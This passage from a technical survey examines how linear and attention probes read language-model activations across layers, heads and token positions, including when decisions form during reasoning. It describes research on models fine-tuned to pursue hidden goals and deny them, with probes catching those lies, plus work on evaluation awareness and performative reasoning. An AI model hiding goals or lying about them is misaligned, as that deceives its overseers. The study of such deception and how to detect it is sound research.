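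The answer is "unable" when exactly one of the heads writes 1, a rule known as exclusive-or. Each head averages 0.5 for both answers, so a probe on either one is at chance. A linear probe on both heads also has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The difference of class means is zero, and whatever weights the probe uses, an "unable" sentence outscores an "able" one in half of the possible pairs, counting ties as half. Accuracy can be misleading, because adding A and B and choosing a suitable cut-off classifies three of the four rows correctly.

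Pooling more sites does not solve this problem if the probe stays linear and none of the sites contains the combination. The probe needs an extra input such as the product of the two heads, since $A + B - 2AB$ equals 1 for "unable" and 0 for "able". Or the researcher can read a later layer, since a feed-forward block can compute such a combination and write the result to the residual stream, where a linear probe can find it. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) makes the same point about heads that retrieve information from a text. If a head's output points towards the answer only after a later feed-forward block transforms it, no linear probe at the head's own layer can detect it.

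### The wrong token or the wrong layer

The signal may also be at a location the probe does not read. Suppose that the decision is readable at a word in the middle of the prompt in half of all runs, and at the last token in the other half. A probe at either location outputs +1 or −1, depending on the decision, when the signal is at that location, and 0 otherwise. Each probe alone has an AUROC of 0.875, while the sum of their outputs has an AUROC of 1.

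Bhattacharyya and Wein found that the token position where a model's choice can be changed shifts across layers. They used patching, which replaces activations in one run with those from another to see whether the output changes. Swapping the activations at "so" and "yet" between runs changed the answer in the early and early-middle layers. At the last token, patching began to change the answer only around layer 15 of 32 in LLaMA-3-8B. A researcher who probed the last token at layer 8 might therefore miss a choice that the activations at "so" or "yet" already determine.

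Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, observed a similar delay in the 64-layer Qwen3.6-27B. The prompt contains a table that pairs languages with symbols, followed by a passage, and asks which symbol stands for the passage's language. Mazaheri patched the activations at the prompt's last tokens with those from a prompt whose passage was in another language. Patching up to layer 33 did not move the answer towards the other language's symbol, but patching from layer 36 did. In Gemma-4-31B, the change came at about the same relative depth. But patching and probing can disagree. A linear probe at the end of the prompt could identify the language even when the question did not require it.

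The best layer also varies between models. Lee and colleagues found that it was layer 14 in Llama, 16 in Mistral and 18 in Qwen. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) predicts whether a request needs a tool. The middle layer does better than the last in Qwen3-4B (0.916 against 0.893) but slightly worse in Qwen3-14B (0.920 against 0.929). In both models, all layers together do better than either layer alone.

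Even within one model, the best layer to probe depends on the label. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), probes on Qwen3-1.7B separate refusals from wrong answers best at the deepest layer, whereas probes for correctness work best in the middle of the network. But a layer that isn't the best can perform almost as well. When Lee and colleagues always used the middle layer, the average AUROC was 0.941, compared with 0.952 for the best layer in each case.

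The best token to probe varies in the same way. In *Why2Speak*, a probe for which of five types of situation the model faces has a balanced accuracy of 0.506 before the reasoning and 0.335 at its end, but the model's decision becomes readable only late. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compares token positions for probes that predict whether a model will emit a particular marker. The position just before the reasoning is best overall, though the strongest probe there has a median AUROC of only 0.661 across four benchmarks. Deeper into the reasoning, scores fall near chance on two of the benchmarks, but on a third benchmark, one probe reaches 0.86 shortly after the response begins.

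### What the residual stream already adds up

These problems may matter less than the examples suggest, because the model does some of the pooling itself when it adds each component's output to the residual stream. For a linear probe with weights $w$, the running total from the first section becomes

$$w \cdot h_i^{l} = w \cdot h_i^{0} + \sum_{k=1}^{l} \left(w \cdot a_i^{k} + w \cdot f_i^{k}\right)$$

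so the score of a probe on one layer is already a sum over many components. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) splits a probe's score in a similar way. It trains linear probes on the contributions of individual heads and gives each head a signed score, positive if the head favours the probe's prediction and negative if it opposes it.

If the sixteen weak heads all write their signals in the same direction at the same token, a probe on one later layer reaches the full AUROC of 0.92. By that layer, a feed-forward block may also have computed the exclusive-or, and attention heads may have copied information from the middle of the prompt to its end. A probe at a single site can therefore read the result of distributed computation.

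The model computes the next token from the last layer at the last position, so it depends on that site whenever it writes an answer. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) measures how many components contribute when a model must infer labels from examples in its prompt. In a Qwen model, 14 attention heads account for half of the direct change in the answer's score when the labels are swapped, and 46 account for 80%. In SmolLM3, 8 heads account for half and 45 for 80%. Most of the direct contribution comes from heads in the last six layers, which copy information that earlier heads have collected. The final feed-forward blocks oppose this contribution, pushing the answer towards the label that was most common in the examples.

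This guarantee does not hold at the pre-reasoning position, where the next token is the first word of the reasoning and may be the same whatever the model later decides. Attention heads at later tokens can retrieve the decision from this position, but each head reads only the residual stream as it stood before its own layer, so none can read the last layer's output. An early decision therefore need not be present in that output and may be easier to find in earlier layers. This fits the results of Esakkiraja and colleagues, whose strongest probes are in the middle-to-late layers.

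Adding outputs can also destroy information. A probe on the residual stream applies the same weights to every component's output, whereas a probe on the separate outputs can weight each one differently. If heads A and B write in different directions, a probe on the stream can still subtract B's noise. If they write in the same direction, the stream contains the signal plus twice the noise, and the AUROC drops from 0.64 to 0.57. If B writes the noise with the opposite sign, the noise cancels and a probe on the stream gets a perfect score. Later heads can also amplify or cancel what an earlier head wrote.

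The available probe results mostly suggest that one good layer is enough. Cox and colleagues' scores are already so high on most of their tasks that there is little room for improvement. Lee and colleagues found that averaging the predictions from five layers raised AUROC by less than 0.01 over the best single layer. However, their labels describe finished answers, not decisions the model has yet to express. It is still unclear whether one layer is enough for tasks where single-site probes do badly.

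### Tracing what a probe reads

A probe that works on one layer may depend on a few earlier computations or on many. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced the scores of such probes back through Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The probes detected toxicity, sentiment, truthfulness and whether a question requires several steps of reasoning. The researchers replaced each model's feed-forward blocks with an approximation built from features, which are active on only some inputs and tend to respond to a recognisable kind of text. This let them measure how much each feature added to a probe's score on a given prompt.

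For toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, two features in the first layer carried most of the signal that the researchers could trace to individual features. One responds to insults about a person's intelligence and the other to strong expletives and slurs. Truthfulness depended on features in later layers, including one that responds to place names, and the researchers judged its signal to be more spread out. For reasoning, one feature appeared in the traces of 71 multi-step prompts and in none of the traces of simple recall questions, yet individual features did not reliably predict the probe's score. Layers with more accurate probes tended to have a few dominant features, most clearly for toxicity. This pattern was weaker in Llama-3.2-1B.

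Palit and colleagues also removed the features that contributed to the probe's score but not to the next word. In Gemma-2-2B, the average toxicity score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, while the truthfulness score fell only from 41.9 to 29.8. Removing the features that contributed to both lowered the truthfulness score to 2.9. In each case, a linear probe on one layer could read the concept, however many features produced it. A decision may have a more complicated origin than these results suggest, because these concepts are properties of the input and the method cannot trace anything its approximation leaves out.

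### Computations that span heads

Attention heads are convenient units to probe, but each head does not necessarily have a single function. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divided the weights of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces that could span several heads. In the attention layer they examined most closely, most of the pieces that control where heads attend had weights in every head.

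Weights alone do not show that heads share a computation, so the researchers tested one behaviour directly. One head in this layer gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and earlier methods would label it the "previous token head". When the researchers removed one piece of the weights, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all the heads that had attended strongly to them. The heads seem to copy largely different information from those tokens, so a probe on one head would get only part of it. Other behaviours are concentrated in fewer heads. For example, a piece that helps detect phrases such as "there is" and "it seems" has most of its weight in two heads.

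*Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) measures how many heads carry an actual choice in a larger model, Qwen3-14B, which has 1,600 heads. The model reads a hospital discharge summary and writes diagnosis codes such as N18.9 during its reasoning. The first letter of each code indicates a broad clinical area. Saha Roy replaced the outputs of selected heads with their averages to see how much of the model's preference for its chosen letter disappeared. He also copied the heads' outputs into a run on another patient's summary, where the model had chosen a different letter, to see how much of the original choice returned.

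| Number of heads | Share of preference removed | Share of choice restored | Restored by random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| 40 | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 1.60 | 0.96 | 0.09 |

A removed share above 1 means the model came to prefer other letters. Forty heads, or 2.5% of the total, are enough to restore most of the choice, but three are not. The relevant heads also change from token to token. In 36% of cases, the model could already name the right letter if forced to answer early, typically seven tokens before it wrote the letter. None of the eight heads that mattered most at that earlier point were among the eight that mattered most at the letter.

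Removing a head can understate its importance, because other components may compensate. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found that a component's direct contribution to an output is larger than the effect of removing it. A small effect from removing one head is therefore weak evidence that the head carried little information.

A significance test for each head is also unreliable. Saha Roy ran his test at places in the text where the model was not choosing a code, with a random letter as the target. Even there, 309 heads had significant positive effects and 282 had negative ones. He therefore subtracted each head's effect at these neutral places before ranking the heads.

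Mazaheri encountered the same problem when he compared prompts that required the model to identify the passage's language with prompts that did not. He measured attention to the passage in 96 heads across four layers. The difference was significant for 94 of them after correction for multiple tests, so the result did not localise the computation. With 200 passages, the test could detect small differences that had little to do with a head's role.

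His patching experiments were more selective, but their results depended on the task. On the language task, one head in layer 39 shifted an internal reading of the language as much as the layer's entire attention output. Two other heads each had about half that effect, and another pushed in the opposite direction with twice the strength. When the model had to track objects as they were swapped, two attention layers contributed similar amounts and no single head dominated.

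Even the dominant head had little control over the final answer. Patching the residual stream at layer 39 switched the answer to the one predicted from the other passage in 29 of 80 cases. Patching the layer's attention output did so in one case, and patching the single head did so in none. Mazaheri also replaced all 14 attention and feed-forward outputs from layers 36 to 42 at once. This had almost no effect on the answer, whereas replacing the residual stream at layer 42 had a large effect. The 14 outputs may not have worked together in their new context, and the residual stream also includes everything written before layer 36. The residual stream is therefore a better first choice than a prominent head's output for a researcher who can read only one site.

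## Combining layers, heads and token positions in one probe

The simplest way to combine layers, heads or token positions is to average the predictions of separate probes. The most complex methods train a small transformer on the activations. A more flexible probe can detect more kinds of signal, but it can also overfit more easily. The studies that compare these methods mostly test probes that predict whether a text is true or an answer is correct, rather than what the model will decide.

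### Averaging separate probes

To average probes, the researcher trains one on each layer as if the other layers did not exist, then takes the mean of their predictions. Lee and colleagues first score every layer by cross-validation within the training data and keep the five layers with the highest AUROC. They then retrain a logistic regression on each of the five and average the probabilities:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{l \in S} \sigma(w_l \cdot h^l + b_l)$$

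Here $S$ is the set of chosen layers and $K$ is their number. The chosen layers tend to be adjacent. For Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, they were layers 17 to 21.

Averaging works well when several layers carry the same signal with different noise, because the noise partly cancels. If one layer carries only the noise that affects another, like head B in the earlier invented example, averaging cannot use it to remove that noise. Averaging also fails when two facts predict the label only in combination.

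Each of these probes has its own weights, so adding layers does not make any one of them overfit more, but poor layers can dilute good ones. On TruthfulQA, the average over all layers had an AUROC of 0.916, against 0.940 for the best single layer and 0.942 for the five chosen layers.

### Concatenating layers or heads

The researcher can instead join the vectors from all layers end to end and train one logistic regression on the result:

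$$\hat{p} = \sigma\left(\sum_l w_l \cdot h^l + b\right)$$

Training now chooses all the weights together, so the probe can give one layer a negative weight to subtract noise from another. It can also isolate what a single layer added to the residual stream. If the weights are $v$ for layer 12 and $-v$ for layer 11, the score is

$$v \cdot h^{12} - v \cdot h^{11} = v \cdot (a^{12} + f^{12})$$

which depends only on the output of layer 12's heads and feed-forward block.

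To separate the heads within a layer, a probe must read each head's own output. Each of Qwen3-4B's 1,152 heads produces 128 numbers per token, so a probe on all of them has 147,456 inputs. The probe is still linear, so it can detect an exclusive-or only if one of the components has already computed it.

With so many inputs, overfitting is a serious risk. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* concatenates all layers at the last prompt token. For Qwen3-4B, this gives the probe 94,720 inputs, counting the starting vector as a layer, but there were only 900 training tasks. The standard remedy is to add a penalty on large weights, $\lambda \sum_l \lVert w_l \rVert^2$, to the training loss. The AUROC on new tasks stayed between 0.935 and 0.949 as $\lambda$ rose from 1 to 100,000. With only 90 training tasks, the AUROC was still 0.894.

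### Attention over tokens

Joining token positions end to end is less practical, because prompts differ in length and the same fact can appear anywhere in them. An attention probe learns which tokens to read. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, apply one to the prompt at a single layer:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_j}}{\sum_k e^{q \cdot h_k}}, \qquad \bar{h} = \sum_j \alpha_j h_j, \qquad \hat{p} = \sigma(w \cdot \bar{h} + b)$$

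The query vector $q$ determines how much weight each token gets, and $w$ determines how the activations there affect the prediction. Training adjusts both.

Suppose a prompt has three tokens, each with a two-entry activation, and let $q$ = (1, 0), $w$ = (0, 1) and $b$ = 0.

| Token | Activations | $q \cdot h_j$ | Weight $\alpha_j$ | $w \cdot h_j$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| play | (2, 3) | 2 | 0.79 | 3 |
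| Shark | (0, −1) | 0 | 0.11 | −1 |
| end marker | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.11 | 0 |

The weighted sum of the last column is 2.25, which gives a probability of 0.91. A plain average over the three tokens is 0.67, which gives a probability of 0.66. A probe with the same $w$ at the end marker alone gives a probability of 0.5, because the score there is 0. The attention probe would still detect "play" if it came at a different position in the next prompt.

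This probe has only $2d+1$ parameters for vectors with $d$ entries, about twice as many as a probe on one site. Since the weights depend on the activations, the score is not linear in them, and the probe can represent some interactions between features. It can overfit by attending to words that happen to accompany one label in the training prompts.

Long prompts can also dilute a strong signal. In the example, "play" gets 79% of the weight, but it would get only 0.7% if there were 999 other tokens with a query score of 0. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained attention probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, but the probes raised too many false alarms on long inputs. Their alternative uses several sets of weights, takes the highest token score for each set, and adds up those scores, so the other tokens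 in a long prompt don't weaken a strong signal.

*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) used attention probes to detect hallucinations, with each probe attending to the response written so far. A test for an early decision has to limit the probe to tokens before the reasoning, because otherwise the probe could read the decision from what the model has written.

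### Attention over layers

The layer where a signal is clearest may differ between prompts, for example if a model resolves easy questions in earlier layers than hard ones. A concatenated probe uses the same weights for every prompt. Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, let the weights vary with the prompt. They take the activations from every layer at the last token of the response and compress each vector to 128 numbers. They pass these vectors, along with one extra learned vector, as a sequence through a small transformer, then apply a linear classifier to the output at the extra vector's position.

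This probe can combine layers in ways that depend on the prompt, subtract noise and represent interactions. It has about 1.1 million parameters for Llama-7B. Its training data included 5,000 questions from each of two trivia datasets and 1,832 from a reasoning dataset. Some versions used several sampled answers per question.

They also tested a simpler probe that compresses each layer in the same way but then concatenates the results. With half as many parameters, it did slightly better on new questions from the two trivia datasets, with AUROCs of 0.827 and 0.870 against 0.820 and 0.866. The attention probe scored 0.007 and 0.017 higher at judging answers about which country a city is in, a type of question neither probe was trained on. The paper emphasises this advantage on unfamiliar questions, but it is uncertain because all of these scores were below 0.58 and some varied by more than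 0.02 between training runs.

### Attention over tokens and layers

Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, combine tokens and layers in two stages. The probe first forms a weighted average of the tokens within each layer, then a weighted average of those layer summaries. In the smaller version, a single learned vector scores each item $x_i$ in the average:

$$s_i = \tanh(w \cdot x_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

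Tanh keeps every score between −1 and 1, so no item can get more than $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the weight of another. In a prompt of 100 tokens, one token can get at most 7% of the total weight. This version can therefore favour some tokens but cannot pick out one word from a long prompt. The larger version uses full self-attention, which lets tokens exchange information before the averaging, and has 35 million parameters on Llama-3.2-3B.

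*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compares four designs for detecting statements that a model has reason to believe are false. All four read the same six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth. Two of them average per-layer probes at one token, one using linear probes and the other using small neural networks with 256 hidden units.

The covariance probe reads all the tokens in the last user message and the model's reply. At each token, it concatenates the activations from the six layers and compresses the result to 64 numbers. It then averages each number over the tokens and measures how the numbers vary together. This lets it detect features that tend to occur at the same tokens, but it ignores token order.

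The axial probe is a small transformer with four blocks. In each block, every site (one layer at one token) attends first to earlier tokens at the same layer, then to the other layers at the same token. For 100 tokens and six layers, this takes 63,600 comparisons, while attending between all pairs of sites would take 360,000. The design makes the fewest assumptions about how a model represents a falsehood, so it has to learn more from its training data. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it on about 153,000 transcripts.

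The table shows the number of parameters in each type of probe for a model with $L$ = 32 layers and vectors of $d$ = 4,096 entries.

| Probe | Formula | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, one token | $d+1$ | 4,097 |
| Attention over tokens, one layer | $2d+1$ | 8,193 |
| Average of five layers | $5(d+1)$ | 20,485 |
| All layers concatenated, one token | $(L+1)d+1$ | 135,169 |
| Two-stage weighted average | $(L+3)d+1$ | 143,361 |
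| Attention over layers | depends on settings | about 1.1 million |
| Covariance, six layers | $768d+33{,}153$ | 3,178,881 |
| Axial, six layers | $256d+6{,}299{,}393$ | 7,347,969 |

A probe's size is only a rough guide to overfitting. When Meyoyan and Del Corro trained their probes on one collection of harmful prompts and tested them on another, ToxicChat, the largest probe did best. Its F1 score, which combines the share of toxic prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that were toxic, was 72.9%, against 64.8% for the smaller attention probe and 53.3% for simple pooling. But they had tens of thousands of training examples. Lee and colleagues found that compressing the activations to three numbers worked better than logistic regression on the whole vector when there were 200 or fewer examples, and worse when there were 500 or more. Researchers can also test how well a probe fits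 meaningless labels.

### Combining layers to predict tool need

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* reports the clearest gain from combining layers. Its benchmark has 18 kinds of task, each with easy, medium and hard versions. An easy task might ask for the capital of France, while a hard one asks about an invented place that the model can only look up. The results below cover the 15 kinds that don't involve a chain of tool calls. The researchers made each model answer without tools and labeled a task as needing a tool if the model failed. They then trained probes to predict this label from activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and tested them on 2,250 new tasks.

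| Model | All layers | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.894 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.948 | 0.916 | 0.893 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.957 | 0.920 | 0.929 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.952 | 0.921 | 0.916 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.927 | 0.894 | 0.880 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.936 | 0.912 | 0.908 |

In every model, the probe on all layers scored 0.024 to 0.033 higher than the better of the probes on the middle layer and the last layer. The paper concludes that information about whether a tool is needed is distributed across the network. But the comparison includes only those two single layers, and another might do better.

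The penalty on large weights may also favour the pooled probe. The paper uses $\lambda$ = 10,000 throughout, which is close to the best value for the pooled probe. If Qwen3-4B's 37 layer vectors were identical copies, the pooled probe could spread each weight over 37 inputs and get the same score with 1/37 of the penalty. The same $\lambda$ therefore restrains a single-layer probe more. Raising $\lambda$ tenfold lowered the pooled probe's AUROC by 0.013 on Qwen3-4B, so tuning $\lambda$ for each probe might have narrowed the gap.

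The label here is whether the model needs a tool, not whether it will call one. By default, the models called tools far more often than necessary, with Qwen3-1.7B making 864 calls on 750 easy tasks. The researchers then started the model's response with a sentence based on the probe's prediction, such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Across the six models, tool calls fell by an average of 38% and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. If the probe had been predicting what the models were already going to do, using its predictions would have changed their behaviour much less.

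### Combining layers to detect errors

Lee and colleagues found that averaging five layers was barely better than using the best single layer. Across three models and three datasets, averaging raised the AUROC by 0.0004 to 0.0086, with the mean rising from 0.952 to 0.954. They estimate that their evaluation could inflate the results by up to 0.010, which is more than any of these gains. The main benefit of averaging is that researchers no longer have to pick one layer.

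The gain is so small because the noise in different layers is highly correlated. Suppose five layers each have an AUROC of 0.952. If their noise were independent, their sum would have an AUROC above 0.999. Under the formula for correlated noise, an increase to only 0.954 implies a correlation of about 0.97 between the noise in any two layers. This is plausible because neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream.

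More flexible ways of combining layers did not help either. Lee and colleagues ran the attention probe of Suresh and colleagues on the same activations and got an average AUROC of 0.928, below the 0.941 of a linear probe on the middle layer. The attention probe had somewhat less training data, because they split the examples into three parts instead of five. Suresh and colleagues had compared their probe with a linear probe on the last layer in five models. When both probes were trained on one answer per question, the attention probe scored 0.001 to 0.025 higher.

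Suresh and colleagues also trained probes on the best single attention head, with erratic results. On Llama-7B, the single-head probe had an AUROC of 0.640, far below the last-layer probe's 0.777. On Gemma-2B, it scored 0.735, slightly above the 0.727 of the attention probe over all layers. A pooled probe is therefore not always better than a probe on one well-chosen site.

### Combining tokens

Attention over tokens produced much larger gains for Miftakhova and Zaytsev. Their probes predict from the prompt whether the model will answer a question incorrectly. They tested five models on three sets of short-answer questions. The attention probe had a higher AUROC than a linear probe in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and question set. The largest gain was 0.183, for Qwen2.5-7B on questions about a given passage, where AUROC rose from 0.586 to 0.770.

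However, the linear probe was a weak baseline because it averaged all prompt tokens at the last layer, although middle layers often carried a stronger signal. Averaging can dilute the signal from a few informative tokens, whereas a probe at the end of the prompt can use what attention heads have already collected there. The results therefore show that choosing tokens is better than averaging them, but leave open whether combining tokens is better than reading the last one. The attention probe had no advantage on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, which most tests of early decisions use.

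Meyoyan and Del Corro also found that learned weights do better than fixed ones. On ToxicChat, the F1 score for Llama-3.2-3B rose from 73.5% with simple pooling to 80.5% with the smaller attention probe and 84.5% with the larger one. The three probes ranked in the same order for GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. All three read every layer and token, so this comparison doesn't measure how well a single layer would have done.

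Hollinsworth and colleagues offer better evidence that reading several tokens can help. They selected multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way all ten times, then added a hint that pushed it towards another answer. After the model answered, they asked whether it would have given the same answer without the hint, and filled in its reply. The probes had to detect when that answer differed from the one the model gave without the hint.

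The covariance and axial probes consistently did better than both averages of per-layer probes, which read only one token. The covariance probe's advantage did not come from size, since it has about half as many parameters as the averaged per-layer probes that use small neural networks. But for Qwen3.5-9B and larger models, comparing the probabilities the model gave to the two possible replies also worked almost perfectly. On false statements about politically sensitive topics by models developed in China, all four probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every model except the smallest, which left little room for pooling to improve the results.

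A probe can also detect lies that cannot be identified from the text alone. Hollinsworth and colleagues used versions of Qwen3.6-27B that had been fine-tuned to pursue hidden goals and deny having them. Two of these models gave the same denial of the same goal, which was a lie from the model that had the goal and true from the other. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so a classifier that read only the text could not have told them apart. The axial probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold set beforehand, it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

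The two models have different weights, so the probe's scores may partly reflect other effects of the fine-tuning. The result also doesn't show that a pooled probe was necessary, since a simpler probe might have worked too.

### From truth and error to decisions

None of these studies trained a probe to predict the model's own decision before its reasoning. Lee et al. and Suresh et al. predicted whether a finished answer was false, and Hollinsworth et al. predicted whether a finished statement was a knowing falsehood. Meyoyan and Del Corro classified the content of a text. Miftakhova and Zaytsev read activations before the answer, as did the tool-need study, but both used them to predict whether the model would fail.

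Results for one label may not carry over to another. Lee and colleagues trained their probes on true and false answers that the model read but did not write. In a small test with Qwen2.5-7B, a probe direction computed as the difference of class means on those answers had an AUROC of 0.477, slightly below chance, on answers the model generated itself. If the direction of the signal can change between reading and writing an answer, the benefit of pooling could change too.

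Most evidence on early decisions comes from single layers. Logical deduction, the task on which Cox and colleagues' probes scored lowest, would be a good test of pooling. If a pooled probe scored much higher on the same runs, the decision would have been present but spread out. If it scored about the same, that would suggest the models had not yet worked out the answer, although a signal that neither probe can detect would give the same result.

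A fair comparison would use only the training runs to choose the single layer, the pooled layers and each probe's penalty. Otherwise the pooled probe might look better because it was compared with a poorly chosen layer, or worse because the researcher chose the single layer that scored best of 36 on the test runs.

### What single-layer probes show

Even if pooling raises the score, single-layer probes can show where in the network the information becomes available. CH-Wang and colleagues trained separate probes after the attention and feed-forward parts of every layer of Llama-2-13B. The probes detected unsupported statements in summaries, dialogue and restaurant descriptions, and reached 95% of their best performance as early as layer 4 of 40. A probe on all the layers at once would have given one score, and that score could have been the same if the information had first appeared at layer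 30.

The weights of a pooled probe don't reliably show which layers carry the signal. A layer that carries none can still have a large weight because the probe uses it to subtract noise. Attention weights are also hard to interpret. Meyoyan and Del Corro's smaller probe attended to layers 17 to 28 on toxic prompts, and to the last two layers and the starting vectors on harmless ones. But on toxic prompts that it misclassified as harmless, it showed the same attention pattern as on harmless prompts. The weights matched the probe's classification, so they don't show where toxic and harmless prompts differ inside the model.

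Pooling over tokens hides timing in the same way. A single probe over all the prompt positions that Ri and colleagues tested might have predicted refusals better than their separate probes, but it would not have shown the steep rise near the end of the prompt. A researcher can recover some of this information by training pooled probes on the first five layers, then the first ten, and so on, to find where the AUROC stops rising. Researchers can do the same with token positions.

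A linear probe on one layer gives a single direction. A researcher can add that direction to the layer's activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. A probe trained on concatenated activations from several layers gives a different direction for each layer. Changing the activations in an early layer also alters those in all later layers, which makes the same experiment harder to design and interpret.

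## When the decision forms during the reasoning

A probe at the pre-reasoning position shows what can be decoded before the model has written anything. To find when the decision becomes final, researchers apply probes at many points in the reasoning and look for commitment, the point after which further text no longer changes the decision. Commitment often comes before the first word when the model is choosing a tool, but it can come close to the end of the reasoning in arithmetic.

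### Three methods

Each method works on a prefix, meaning the prompt plus the reasoning up to some point. With a probe, the researcher predicts the final answer from the activations in the prefix, then repeats this for longer prefixes. For a multiple-choice question, this gives each option a probability that rises and falls as the reasoning continues.

Forced answering, which Lanham and colleagues used in 2023, makes the model itself answer partway through its reasoning. Software cuts the reasoning off, inserts the marker that closes it, adds the opening words of an answer and records how the model continues. The method needs no training and also works for open-ended answers. But, as in the test with dots, the model may still work something out in the tokens between the cut and its answer. Some models also keep reasoning after the cut. *OS-Pruner* (2026) reports this for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B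 when the cut comes very early, whereas GPT-OSS-20B consistently gives only an answer.

A text monitor is a second language model that predicts the first model's final answer from the text of the prefix alone. If the probe and the forced answer match the final answer long before the monitor can predict it, the text lags behind the decision.

### An early test on arithmetic

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, asked whether models solve a problem before or while writing out the steps. A typical problem is "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The model needs one step to find B and two to find A. The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each variable, layer and token position on 10,000 problems, and tested the probes on 2,000 others.

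In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe on the prompt recovered B with 99.7% accuracy and A with 54.7%. Once the model had begun to write its steps, probes recovered A every time. Across nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, probe accuracy before the reasoning was at least 86.5% for B and at most 72.5% for A. When the answer took three steps, accuracy before the reasoning was 25.1% in Qwen2.5-7B. Kudo and colleagues counted a value as computed once probe accuracy passed 90%, and concluded that the models solve single steps in advance and longer calculations during the reasoning. However, 54.7% is well above the accuracy of guessing among ten digits, so some information about A was present before the reasoning began.

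Some problems included an equation that the answer did not depend on. Probes recovered its value before the reasoning began in 99.1% of cases, so a value can be decodable without affecting the decision.

The researchers then used patching on Qwen2.5-7B. They replaced the activations from which B was decodable with activations from a problem where B had a different value. When the model wrote its own steps after the patch, its final answer matched the new value of B in all 2,000 test cases. When they made it continue from the original written steps, its answer always matched those steps. The early value therefore affected the answer through what the model wrote, and the written steps could override it.

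### Reasoning Theater

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applied all three methods to two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. It used two four-option multiple-choice benchmarks. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions that tend to need several steps. The text monitor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which could reply "N/A" if the text showed no leaning toward an answer yet.

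On a history question about the term "New World Order", the probe gave one option a probability above 90% from the start. DeepSeek-R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. On a question about Python 3, the probe first predicted an option that uses Python 2 syntax. Its prediction changed at the 38th step, when the text mentioned the difference between the versions.

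Boppana and colleagues call the first kind of reasoning performative because it reads like deliberation even though the model is already confident in its answer. Goodfire, where most of the researchers work, adds in its summary, *Reasoning Theater*, that the word does not imply deception.

Averaged over all positions in DeepSeek-R1's responses to MMLU-Redux, the best attention probe predicted the final answer with 88.0% accuracy, while the best linear probe on a single token reached 31.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. An attention probe trained on random labels reached only 28.2%, which suggests that the attention probe was not solving the questions itself.

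The attention probe can read the answer from wherever in the prefix it is clearest, while the linear probe can only read the last token. Single-token probes worked for Cox and colleagues and for Kudo and colleagues, but those probes always read from a fixed position. Here, one set of weights had to work at any position in a long text.

The comparison may exaggerate the linear probe's weakness, because Boppana and colleagues trained it with the settings that worked best for the attention probe. Such settings can determine how well a probe performs, since the attention probe scored only about 25% with a learning rate a hundred times lower.

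In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) found a similar but smaller gap in seven reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill, Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families. They used small neural networks as probes to predict whether the final reply would be harmful. Reading only the last token gave an average AUROC of 0.720, while pooling the scores by taking the maximum over all tokens so far gave 0.925. The last-token score changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, so any single reading was unreliable. They trained most of the probes on text the model had not written. When they trained on the model's own responses, the last-token average rose to about 0.86, compared with 0.96 with pooling.

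Similarly, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026) found in *Where CoT Reasoning Commits* that some attention heads in LLaMA and Qwen models steadily favour one option during the reasoning, while others fluctuate.

### Easy and hard questions

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer often matched the final answer from the beginning, while the text monitor took longer to match it. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started lower and improved more gradually. To quantify the difference, Boppana and colleagues measured the slope of each method's accuracy over the reasoning and took the difference between slopes. For example, if the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 80% to 100% while the monitor's rises from 30% to 100%, the slopes are 0.2 and 0.7, and the difference is 0.5.

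The table gives these differences, along with the results of stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident, as listed by Goodfire.

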